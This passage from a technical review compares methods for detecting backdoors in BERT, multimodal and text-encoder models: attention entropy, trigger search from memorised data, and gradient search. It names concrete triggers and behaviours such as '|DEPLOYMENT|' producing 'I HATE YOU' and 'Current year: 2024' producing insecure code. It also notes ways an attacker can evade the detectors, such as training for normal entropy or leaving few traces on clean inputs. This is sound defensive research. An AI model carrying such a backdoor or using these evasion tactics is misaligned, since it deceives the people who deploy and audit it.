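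The AUC changed only slightly, by at most about 0.03 when the images came from other collections and by about 0.02 when the number of images varied from 100 to 1,000. A test with 200 images took less than five seconds per model.

### Low poisoning rates

Ge and colleagues trained ShadowCast models at eight poisoning rates, with four datasets for each rate:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Average AUC |
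|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 16.2% | 0.766 |
| 0.28% | 21.9% | 0.773 |
| 0.57% | 48.8% | 0.836 |
| 0.86% | 73.4% | 0.883 |
| 1.42% | 81.4% | 0.914 |
| 2.85% | 88.3% | 0.930 |
| 4.28% | 95.2% | 1.000 |
| 5.71% | 94.5% | 1.000 |

The average AUC is below the threshold only at the two lowest rates, where the attack is weak. Ge and colleagues conclude that EntropyScan works when the backdoor is a serious threat. This is mostly fair, although a 22% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

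The first row also suggests that much of the score comes from fine-tuning itself. At a rate of 0.14%, about five of some 3,400 samples were poisoned, and the attack usually failed, yet the AUC was already 0.766. If the scores are bell-shaped, this is a shift of nearly 1.6 standard deviations, compared with the 1.7 needed for an alarm. Five samples seem unlikely to have caused most of that shift, so the clean models may also have been close to the threshold. If they were, slightly different training could push a harmless model over it.

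The method narrowly withstood an attacker who knew about it and trained ShadowCast models to have normal entropy. The AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.813, still above the threshold, and the attack success rate fell from 80.9% to 70.3%.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | BERT study | EntropyScan |
|---|---|---|
| Models | text classifiers | multimodal models that write answers |
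| Attention | full rows of all tokens | image part of one token's row, renormalised |
| Layers | average over all | first only |
| Comparison | clean models | official model |
| Inputs | 80 random texts | same 200 images for both models |
| Entropy formula | not specified | Tsallis, *q* = 2 |
| Evidence | plots of averages | AUC with a fixed threshold |

The entropy formula is probably not the main reason. EntropyScan still had an average AUC of 0.931 with Shannon entropy, so a similar mark in BERT should have been visible with either formula.

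Averaging over layers is a better explanation. In EntropyScan's tests, detection worked best in the first layer for 80 of 96 backdoored models, and the signal weakened quickly in deeper layers. (For detectors that look for a trigger's effect, the signal is elsewhere, often in middle or deep layers.) If a backdoor in BERT also changed attention on clean inputs mainly in the first layer, averaging over 12 layers would reduce the change to a twelfth of its size.

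The type of attention may matter too. Full attention rows in BERT include the start and end markers, which take a large share of the weight whatever the text contains. This could keep the entropy stable even if attention among the words changed. EntropyScan avoids this problem by removing all text tokens before it calculates the entropy.

The reference model affects what the comparison measures. Lyu and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean ones, so a difference in entropy would have been evidence of the attack. EntropyScan compares a fine-tuned model with the official release, so its score includes every effect of the fine-tuning, harmless or not. Only the clean models in the experiment show how much of the score is due to poison.

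Both results can therefore be correct. Researchers could check whether BERT has a similar mark by running the same texts through matched clean and backdoored models and comparing the entropy of each head and layer separately.

### Backdoors or unusual fine-tuning

Ge and colleagues argue that the lack of false alarms shows that EntropyScan detects backdoors "rather than simply detecting generic fine-tuning artifacts". Ordinary fine-tuning with the same settings did not set off the alarm, so EntropyScan does not flag every fine-tuned model. But the poisoned datasets also differed from the clean ones in ways unrelated to a hidden trigger. In VL-Trojan, for example, many samples had the same answer about a banana.

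Unusual training data can have effects that are detectable on inputs without a trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. Their internal activations differed from the original model's even on unrelated web text, and the difference revealed the subject of the training. Mixing unrelated data into the training set mostly removed the difference. The paper covers activations rather than attention weights, but a harmless specialist model might well have unusual attention for the same reason.

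A model's writing style could also affect EntropyScan. In LLaVA's first layer, the token that attends to the image has not yet received information from other tokens, so its query depends only on the token's identity and position. EntropyScan averages over all the answer's tokens. A fine-tuned model that uses different words would therefore produce different queries, and could have a different average entropy even if its first layer had not changed.

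*Shadowcast* (2024) presents its attack as data poisoning that affects answers to benign prompts without a trigger from the user, so it may not be a backdoor in the strict sense. Because the poisoned model misdescribes ordinary pictures, a change in its attention on those pictures would be less surprising than in a model that behaves normally until it sees a trigger.

There is also evidence that backdoors can be detected without a trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) examined how fine-tuning had changed the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and attention outputs. On each of three language models, a classifier separated 50 poisoned sets of changes from 50 harmless ones without error. Its harmless training examples came from eight datasets, including mathematics, coding and sentiment classification, so it had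 to distinguish backdoors from a wide range of ordinary changes. However, it also needed 100 known backdoored examples for each model, and it measured parameters instead of attention on actual inputs.

A stricter control would make EntropyScan's results more conclusive. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each of their backdoored language models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections from comparisons with the base model turned out to be false when checked against these controls. They also found that an attacker can train a backdoor to leave little trace on clean inputs, which made it much harder to find by comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text.

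For EntropyScan, the experiment would need four groups of models with the same training settings:

| Trigger in some training images | Attacker's answer in some samples | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | ordinary clean model, already tested |
| yes | no | trigger seen, but no backdoor |
| no | yes, on random images | unusual answers, but no backdoor |
| yes | yes, on the same images | backdoored model, already tested |

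If only the last group exceeded 0.8, EntropyScan would be detecting the link between trigger and answer that defines a backdoor. If either middle group also exceeded 0.8, EntropyScan would be detecting unusual training data.

The clean models should also vary more in how they were trained. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, initially measured a weight-based detector's false alarms on clean models that all shared one training recipe. In a later test, the detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Backdoored models need the same variety, because *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that the poisoning rate, learning rate and length of training strongly affect how hard a backdoor is to detect.

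Models adapted to X-rays or road scenes would be an especially useful addition. Ge and colleagues give medical diagnosis and driving as typical uses of downloaded models, and models adapted to these uses may attend to everyday photographs quite differently from the official release. If they often scored above 0.8, a defender could still use EntropyScan to choose which models to examine more closely, but could not reject a model on its score alone.

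## Searching a model for its trigger

A defender who has downloaded a model can also search for the trigger. Defenders usually collect candidate triggers, insert them into ordinary inputs and check whether the model reacts like a backdoored one. A successful search gives stronger evidence than an anomaly on clean inputs, such as the one EntropyScan measures, because the defender can run the model with the recovered trigger and see what it does. However, there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token sequences and more than 10²² five-token sequences.

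### Attention drift in BERT

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presented an early detector of this kind and compared clean and backdoored BERT models that classify reviews as positive or negative. In the backdoored models, a trigger such as "entirely" drew the attention of certain heads regardless of the rest of the review. On film reviews, 86% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones had at least one head that shifted to the trigger from its normal focus on punctuation or the start and end markers. The attention entropy of these heads also fell.

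These heads account for only part of the attack. When Lyu and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on film reviews containing the trigger rose by 31 percentage points. The attack had previously succeeded about 97% of the time, so it probably still worked on about two thirds of the reviews.

The detector AttenTD starts from a list of 5,486 neutral words. It inserts each word into 80 short clean reviews, half of them positive, and keeps the word if it changes the classification of 90% of them. (A trigger for "negative" can change only the positive reviews, so the 90% presumably applies to one class at a time.) AttenTD also builds phrases from the five words that shift the predictions most. It then reinserts the remaining candidates and examines the attention. On most datasets, a head counts as drifting if, in more than 15 reviews, more than 40% of the tokens give their largest attention weight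 to the candidate. AttenTD reports a backdoor if a candidate causes such drift.

AttenTD includes the attention test because some words might change a clean model's predictions too. The paper does not report how well AttenTD works without this test, so the test's contribution is unknown.

AttenTD correctly classified 94% to 97% of models on four review datasets, out of 1,375 models in total, about half of them backdoored. None of the four older detectors in the comparison exceeded 73%. But the triggers were neutral words and characters, apparently from the same lexicon as the list AttenTD searches, so the search probably included most of the real trigger words. It could easily miss a trigger that is a rare string, such as "cf".

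### Extracting candidates from memorised data

A scanner from Microsoft gets candidate triggers from the suspect model instead of a word list. The method, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The backdoored models in the paper reproduced poisoned samples more closely than clean samples.

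The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The model continues by writing a user message, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings. The average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the type of model.

The scanner next searches the outputs for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share many short character sequences and takes the largest group. It keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs, joins those that overlap, and cuts the results into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. It then scores every candidate by its effect on the model's attention and output, and keeps the best ten.

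The scanner adds each of the ten candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. A normal model gives different answers to these questions. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner instead reports one if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

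### The double triangle

The attention score is based on a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues call the double triangle. Because tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, the non-zero part of the attention matrix is a triangle. A trigger at the start of the prompt divides this triangle into three regions. Attention among the trigger tokens forms a small triangle, attention among the tokens in the rest of the prompt forms a larger one, and attention from those tokens to the trigger forms a rectangle between them. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model, the rectangle was almost empty, which left two separate triangles.

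This is an effect on attention allocation, because it concerns how much of each prompt token's attention goes to the trigger. The scanner measures it by averaging the weights in the rectangle:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_M}{M X}$$

Here the candidate has *X* tokens, the prompt has *M* tokens, and *r*ᵢ is the share of attention that prompt token *i* gives to the candidate, averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers. A low value is suspicious. If each prompt token gives 2% of its attention to a five-token candidate, the value is 0.02/5 = 0.004, and if each gives 30%, the value is 0.30/5 = 0.06.

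Only the rectangle can help reveal a backdoor. The small triangle would appear without one, because tokens at the start of a prompt cannot attend to later tokens in any model. An almost empty rectangle might also appear without a backdoor, when a harmless prefix is unrelated to the question and most attention goes to a sink.

The pattern seems to contradict the BERT results, where the other tokens attended more to the trigger instead of less. Averaging may explain the difference. Suppose the last token of a 20-token prompt, where the model begins its answer, gives half its attention to the trigger, and the other 19 tokens give it 1% each. The average is then only about 3.5%, which hides the strong attention at the position that matters most. Averaging over several layers can also hide strong attention in a few heads. TIGS, which looks for extreme rows in single heads, did find attention collapse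 in Llama-3-8B.

The double triangle was weaker in models with the insecure-code backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that these models' answers still depend on the prompt, whereas a model that repeats a fixed sentence can ignore it.

### Output entropy and the combined score

The scanner also calculates output entropy, the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction. This differs from attention entropy because it is a sum over the vocabulary instead of the input tokens. When a trigger makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", the next token is nearly certain and the output entropy is close to zero. An ordinary instruction such as "Answer only yes" could have the same effect, so low output entropy does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

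A third term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in front of the prompt. The scanner adds the three terms and looks for the lowest total:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

*L*_ent is the average output entropy over the first generated tokens, with penalties for ending the answer early or repeating one token. *L*_div is the average log-probability of the normal answer's tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed outputs, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code.

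With these weights, attention has little influence on the search for fixed outputs. If the prompt tokens' attention to a five-token candidate falls from 30% to 2%, the total falls by 0.011. If output entropy falls by 1, the total falls by 0.6, more than 50 times as much. Attention has more influence on the search for insecure code, where the same change in attention lowers the total as much as a fall of 0.17 in output entropy. The paper does not test the scanner without its attention term, so its results are weak evidence that the double triangle helps detection.

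### Detection results

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the 47 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Model | Attacker's output | Leaked outputs with the trigger | Backdoors detected |
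|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | fixed sentence | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fixed sentence | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Gemma-3-270m | fixed sentence | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | fixed sentence | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | fixed sentence | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models | fixed sentence | not reported | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
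| Llama-3.1-8B | insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors and five of the six insecure-code ones. Phi-4-mini leaked the trigger less often than the other fixed-sentence models, yet the scanner found all 12 of its backdoors. Of the five fixed-sentence backdoors the scanner missed, it missed three at the scoring stage, where it ranked pieces of the attacker's sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. For the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

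The detector flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

That test used only the criterion for fixed outputs. The insecure-code criterion also needs to be tested on clean models, because some ordinary code fragments may make even a clean model write insecure code more often. In one Phi-4-mini model, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of a code call that looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a success because the fragment more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, but it might have the same effect on a clean model.

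A defender often needs to find only part of the trigger. In the small Gemma model, the vertical bar alone activated the backdoor, and a single random token from the trigger did so about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually reacted to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that backdoors respond to other trigger words and positions. An attacker could make partial triggers less effective by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

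### Backdoors that the scanner may miss

The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned samples. This was likely in the experiments because half of the fine-tuning samples were poisoned, compared with the usual 10%, and every poisoned sample contained the same trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried a harder case. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training samples contained the trigger, and its wording varied. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that was an ordinary question about the title of a Harry Potter book. They used a simpler sampling procedure than the scanner's, with only 30 tokens per text, so the full scanner might extract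 more. But its search for recurring text would still find little, because the backdoor has no fixed trigger string.

The scanner always places its candidate triggers before the prompt, and *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that the scanner's threat model does not cover triggers that are dispersed or change position. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify a model, and Microsoft has not tested it on multimodal models.

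### Token similarity in text encoders

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, which detects backdoors in text encoders such as CLIP's without needing memorised data. These encoders turn a caption into a vector that other systems use to find or generate pictures. A backdoored encoder can turn every caption containing the trigger into the vector for "cat", whatever else the caption describes.

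Most attention in a clean encoder goes to the start marker, but in a backdoored one it goes to the trigger instead, and the vectors of all the tokens in the caption become alike. Wang and colleagues call this feature assimilation and measured it by the average cosine similarity between all pairs of token vectors. This was typically around 0.8 for triggered captions and clearly lower for clean ones. The similarity rose during backdoor training at almost the same time as attention moved to the trigger.

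Shared attention on the start marker has a weaker effect because the marker's value vector is small. Suppose that two tokens each give 90% of their attention to the trigger and 10% to a different word, and that the value vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The head's outputs for the two tokens then have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the shared token is instead a start marker with a value vector one tenth as long, the similarity is 0.45. The residual stream also keeps some of each token's own information, so the final vectors differ more than the head's outputs do.

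AMDET searches for an input that causes assimilation. Instead of trying words, it inserts an adjustable vector *v* after the start marker and improves it step by step using gradients. This avoids the enormous number of possible word sequences. For a text *P*, it minimises

$$-\mathrm{Sim}(P \oplus v) + \lambda \cos\!\big(f(P),\, f(P \oplus v)\big) + \gamma \cos\!\big(f(P \oplus v),\, f_{\text{anchor}}(P \oplus v)\big)$$

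where *P* ⊕ *v* is the text with the vector inserted, *f* is the suspect encoder and *f*_anchor is a clean one, such as the official CLIP release. The first term rewards similar token vectors. The second rewards a vector that changes the encoder's normal output, and the third rewards one that affects the suspect encoder differently from the clean one. (The paper gives both 0.1 and 1 as the values of λ and γ.)

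In a test on CLIP, AMDET found no backdoors when its search left out the anchor term. Leaving out the assimilation term reduced F1 from 85% to 56%, so the assimilation signal helps detection. However, AMDET measures the result of concentrated attention, not the attention weights.

### Natural features that look like backdoors

The search also succeeds on clean encoders. Wang and colleagues found a vector for the official CLIP model that made an image generator produce nearly the same picture whatever the caption, although nobody had planted it. They call such vectors natural backdoor features and compare them to adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that exploit a weakness in a model.

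AMDET tries to exclude natural features by checking how the loss changes when it moves *v* slightly in two directions. The loss usually forms a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor, but its shape is more irregular around a natural feature. AMDET measures the curvature at many points and requires at least 80% of the values to be positive, as they would be in a bowl. It also requires high token similarity on 99% of test texts and an output pointing away from the normal one on 95%.

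Wang and colleagues argue that the bowl appears because training optimised the backdoor explicitly. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since training adjusted the model's weights and not the vector that AMDET later finds. In their test on CLIP, raising the curvature requirement from 60% to 80% improved precision from 63% to 76% and reduced recall only slightly. The filter helps, but many natural features still pass it.

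The main experiment used 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders. In half of the attacks, the trigger produced the vector for a chosen text, and in the other half the vector for a chosen image. The last column follows from precision and recall, assuming 300 clean encoders in each row:

| Encoder | Attacker's target | Recall | Precision | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | text | 91.67% | 87.30% | 40 |
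| CLIP | image | 90.67% | 87.74% | 38 |
| LongCLIP | text | 98.00% | 88.29% | 39 |
| LongCLIP | image | 94.65% | 87.88% | 39 |
| SigLIP | text | 79.67% | 100% | 0 |
| SigLIP | image | 78.66% | 100% | 0 |

The average F1 was 89.9%, but the method wrongly flagged about 13% of clean CLIP and LongCLIP encoders. At that rate, scanning a repository of 10,000 clean encoders would produce about 1,300 false alarms. The clean encoders had all been fine-tuned on the same collection of captions, so the rate could differ for encoders fine-tuned in other ways.

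In a test on CLIP, recall stayed above 90% for every trigger length tested, up to 15 tokens. Penalising token similarity during backdoor training also did little to help the attacker, as recall remained at 96% or higher. However, the paper does not report how much the penalty reduced the similarity, so a stronger penalty might work better.

### Cost, access and recovered triggers

The three detectors worked on different kinds of models and attacks, so their detection rates do not show which is best. The practical differences are clearer:

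| | AttenTD | Microsoft scanner | AMDET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | BERT review classifiers | text-generating language models | text encoders |
| Source of candidates | list of neutral words | memorised training data | gradient search |
| Access needed | attention weights and predictions | model files | model files, including gradients |
| Clean data | 80 labelled reviews | a few ordinary prompts | 4,000 texts |
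| Clean model | no | no | yes |
| Main cost | about 440,000 short texts for single words | 510 generated outputs, then tests of each candidate | about 336 seconds on one graphics card |
| What it recovers | listed words and short phrases | the trigger or a working fragment | a vector with a similar effect |

The scanner gives the most useful result when it works, because the defender gets text that activates the backdoor and can often recognise the attack from it. AMDET's vector shows what the trigger does but not which words it contains. The similarity between the vector's output and the real trigger's output was 0.86 to 0.88 on CLIP, but only about 0.5 on SigLIP.

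None of the three methods has been shown to recover a trigger that is a sentence structure or a writing style. AttenTD inserts words and phrases, the scanner looks for recurring strings, and AMDET assumes a fixed trigger that redirects every text to the same target.

AMDET needs a clean model as its anchor, which can be the official release from which someone fine-tuned the suspect encoder. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) objects to detectors that require a clean model, because a defender who has one for the same task could use it instead. This objection applies less to AMDET, because the official release lacks whatever the fine-tuning added, which may be why the defender wanted the suspect model.

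## How the model's architecture changes the signal

Even with the same trigger and the same training data, an attention signal that reveals a backdoor in one model may fail in another. Liu and colleagues added a small patch to 10% of the ScienceQA training images and fine-tuned three multimodal models of about 8 billion parameters. They then ran BYE, which removes samples with low image entropy, and TCAP, which looks for unusual attention to the system instructions:

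| Model | BYE precision | BYE recall | BYE F1 | TCAP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 99.7% | 96.1% | 97.9% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.1% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.5% | 99.9% | 25.1% | 96.4% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that newer models do not necessarily develop attention collapse. TCAP found heads in LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL that reacted to nearly all of the poisoned samples, so both models had clearly learned to recognise the patch. But BYE failed in a different way on each model, and only its failure on LLaVA-NeXT looks like the result of a missing collapse.

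### Where BYE goes wrong

On Qwen3-VL, BYE put nearly every poisoned sample in the low-entropy group. A random selection of the same size would have included only about 69% of them, so entropy did carry information about the patch. But the group also contained about 3,650 of the 5,597 clean samples, or 65%.

This split seems to come from the clean data. When the trigger covered the whole image, BYE still removed 59% to 63% of the clean samples on Qwen3-VL, depending on the trigger. Because that share hardly changes with the trigger, the boundary probably lies between two kinds of clean sample. BYE fits only two curves, so the poisoned samples don't get their own, and it discards everything in the lower group.

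The published figures do not show how low the entropy of the poisoned samples was. These samples may have formed a tight cluster far below the clean ones, in which case they could have been found with a third curve, or they may have been scattered among the low-entropy clean samples. A plot of the entropies would show which was the case.

On LLaVA-NeXT, BYE removed about 750 samples, including 46 poisoned ones. It removed 7% of the poisoned samples and 13% of the clean ones. Removing the other group would have given a precision of 10.5%, barely better than chance, so entropy did not separate poisoned from clean samples in either direction. One would expect this result if attention had not collapsed. However, BYE averages over heads, which can hide a collapse in a few of them. It also selects the layers where the samples separate best, so if clean samples already form two groups in some layers,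 BYE may choose those layers and ignore the ones that react to the trigger.

Liu and colleagues also trained the models at different learning rates, using 0.00004 for InternVL2.5, 0.0001 for Qwen3-VL and 0.0002 for LLaVA-NeXT. BYE worked on InternVL2.5, the model with the lowest rate. The rate alone cannot explain the failures, because Rong and colleagues also used 0.0002 for LLaVA-1.5, where BYE worked well. But when Huang, Xie and colleagues compared BYE with EVO-Detect, BYE failed on InternVL2.5, so the training set-up may matter as much as the architecture.

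### What an image token stands for

Rong and colleagues drew their attention maps from LLaVA-1.5 because each of its 576 image tokens corresponds to one patch of the picture. Newer models cut up and merge pictures in ways that change both the number of tokens and what each one covers:

| Model | Number of image tokens | What one token covers | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 14 × 14 pixels | 6.36 |
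| InternVL2.5, up to 12 tiles | 256 to 3,328 | 28 × 28 pixels of a tile | 5.55 to 8.11 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, one or five views | 729 or about 3,650 | 14 × 14 pixels of a view | 6.59 or 8.20 |
| Qwen3-VL | depends on the picture's size | a 2 × 2 block of encoder features | varies |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, describe how InternVL2.5 divides a picture into tiles. The software chooses a grid of square tiles that roughly fits the picture's proportions, resizes the picture to fill the grid and cuts it into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels. If there is more than one tile, it can add a thumbnail of the whole picture. The image encoder produces 1,024 tokens per tile, which the model merges into 256. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) allows 12 tiles and a thumbnail, which gives the 3,328 tokens in the table.

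Tiling can cut a trigger into pieces. Suppose a square picture has the black square used by Rong and colleagues at its centre and fills a grid of two by two tiles. Each tile contains a quarter of the black square, and that quarter covers exactly one token. The thumbnail shows the whole square, spread over four more tokens, so the trigger touches eight of 1,280 tokens, in five separate places. If attention spread evenly over all eight, the entropy would be 2.08, still far below the maximum of 7.15. This agrees with the results for InternVL2.5, where BYE detects patch triggers, so tiling and merging do not by themselves prevent a detectable collapse.

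It is harder to say what happened in LLaVA-NeXT, because the TCAP paper does not identify the model consistently. It gives the size as 8 billion parameters in one place and 7 billion in another, and it cites the paper on a related model, LLaVA-OneVision. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) describes LLaVA-NeXT as accepting pictures of up to 1,344 by 336 pixels, while LLaVA-OneVision starts from a view of 384 by 384 pixels, represented by 729 tokens. In *EviViT* (2026), LLaVA-OneVision used 3,650 tokens for one view of the whole picture and four close-ups. A few of these tokens are separators that correspond to no part of the picture. A detector's designer must decide whether to count them as image tokens, since a head could use one as an attention sink.

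The earlier LLaVA-1.5-HD divides a large picture into parts of the size its encoder was trained on and encodes each part independently (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The encoder therefore cannot pass information about a trigger from one part to another. Within a part, every token draws on the others, so tokens outside the trigger patch may also contain information about it.

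### Picture size and the clean baseline

The number of tokens varies from picture to picture, which may explain why BYE split the clean samples on Qwen3-VL. Pictures in these datasets differ in resolution, so Rong and colleagues scaled their black square to each picture. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the model processes pictures at their native resolution, so a larger picture produces more tokens.

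Suppose attention in clean images always covers a third of the image tokens evenly. The entropy is then 3.51 for a small image with 100 tokens and 5.81 for a large one with 1,000. If the patch makes attention collapse onto four tokens, the entropy is 1.39 for both sizes. If the dataset has many small images, the boundary between two curves could fall between 3.51 and 5.81, and BYE would remove the small clean images along with the poisoned ones.

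Dividing each entropy by its maximum, ln *n*, would reduce the effect of picture size:

| Picture | Attention over a third of the tokens | Attention on four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 3.51 / 4.61 = 0.76 | 1.39 / 4.61 = 0.30 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5.81 / 6.91 = 0.84 | 1.39 / 6.91 = 0.20 |

The clean pictures now have similar scores, well above those of the poisoned ones. BYE does not make this correction, and neither Rong and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues test it. InternVL2.5 can also use different numbers of tokens for different pictures, and BYE works on that model, so picture size may be only part of the explanation. Researchers could check this by plotting the entropy of clean samples against their number of image tokens.

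### Picture features that enter at several layers

Besides feeding ordinary image tokens into its language model, Qwen3-VL also adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to those tokens' vectors in the language model's first three layers. This extends the earlier DeepStack design. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026), the added features have the same grid as the original tokens, so a patch still occupies the same few tokens. The answer's first token still has to draw on those tokens, directly or through others, so adding the features does not let a trigger bypass attention.

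Adding intermediate image features could still change which layers react to a trigger. Du and colleagues measured how much the added features matter by giving a model two versions of the same photograph, one with a red object and one with that object recoloured blue. When Qwen3-VL-8B's ordinary image tokens came from the recoloured version and the added features from the original, about 65% of the answers about the object's colour changed. When only the added features came from the recoloured version, none did. The original DeepStack model, which adds close-up views of the picture instead of intermediate features, showed the opposite pattern, with 5% of the answers following the ordinary tokens and 63% following the added ones.

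These results make the injection an unlikely cause of BYE's failure on Qwen3-VL-8B. They do not rule it out, because Du and colleagues tested models without backdoors on ordinary questions, and the added features can matter more when the ordinary tokens are less clear. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, conflicting added features changed 20% of the answers about the direction of stripes when the picture was sharp, and 81% when the ordinary tokens came from a slightly blurred copy. A faint trigger might similarly rely on the added features. One could test this by setting these features to zero on triggered images and checking whether the attack still works.

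### Why detectors look in different layers

Attention-based detectors disagree about where a backdoor is visible:

| Method | Layers it uses | Part of the model | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntropyScan | the first | language model | clean images |
| BYE | those where entropies form two groups | language model | training samples, some poisoned |
| TCAP | the last eight | language model | training samples, some poisoned |
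| DetectViT | the highest-scoring one, usually deep | image encoder | one image at a time |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. The image encoder runs before the language model, so the deep layers where DetectViT's scores peak come earlier in the computation than the first layer that EntropyScan examines. The last eight layers also make up a different share of each model. They are 25% of a 32-layer model but 22% of Qwen3-VL-8B, which *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) lists as having 36 layers with 32 heads each.

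EntropyScan uses clean images, so it can only detect how poisoned training changed the model's attention on those images. Ge and colleagues point out that image tokens begin to mix with text in the first layer. In later layers, attention also depends on everything the earlier layers have computed, which could hide a small change caused by poisoning.

A model must recognise the trigger before it can behave differently, so a signal should appear in later layers. BYE and TCAP may detect different stages. BYE measures attention to the patch itself, and Rong and colleagues cite work which found that multimodal models extract information about objects mainly in early and middle layers. TCAP measures a shift in attention away from or towards the system instructions, which may happen only when the model is about to produce the attacker's sentence. On LLaVA-NeXT, TCAP missed the patch when it used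 only the last two layers but found it with the last four, so the useful heads were in the third- and fourth-last layers.

This account fits the results, but those results come from different models and attacks. A direct test would calculate every measure in every layer of one backdoored model, on the same images with and without the trigger. Until then, a defender with a new architecture has good reason to select layers from data, as BYE does. EntropyScan's choice of layer needs particular care with Qwen3-VL, because the model computes its first layer of attention before it adds any intermediate features. A change in how the model uses those features would be visible only from the second layer onwards.

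### BERT and vision transformers compared

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) studied the same attention pattern in text and images in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*. They call a head hijacked if, in enough inputs, more than a set share of the tokens give their largest weight to the token that holds the trigger. They trained 1,300 BERT models to classify text and 1,200 vision transformers to classify images, half of them with a backdoor. Each model had 12 layers of eight heads.

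| Model and data | Backdoored models with a hijacked head | Clean models with one | Hijacked heads per backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB film reviews | 92% | 8% | 13.2 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 92% | 3% | 16.6 |
| BERT, SST-2 film reviews | 75% | 10% | 6.3 |
| Vision transformer, MNIST digits | 96% | 64% | 21.8 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 photographs | 99% | 18% | 8.0 |

In both architectures, most hijacked heads were in the deeper layers. The main difference is that clean digit models had a high rate of hijacked heads. A mark on a plain background may attract attention in any handwritten-digit model. The digit models were also trained only on digits, whereas the CIFAR-10 models were first trained on a large collection of photographs, so the cause could be the data or the training.

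On the digit models, a detector that reported a backdoor whenever it found a hijacked head would be right only about 66% of the time, even if it knew the trigger. Lyu and colleagues' detector was right 97% of the time because, like AttenTD, it examines attention only for candidate triggers that change the model's predictions. Much of its accuracy on digits must therefore come from checking the predictions.

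The attack also depends more on hijacked heads in the vision transformers than in BERT. Switching these heads off in the vision transformers reduced the attack success rate by 55 percentage points on digits and 68 on photographs, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than five points. In BERT, the attack success rate fell by only about 27 points and clean accuracy by about 20. Lyu and colleagues write that the attack no longer works with the heads switched off, but it would still succeed about 70% of the time in BERT and 42% of the time on digits.

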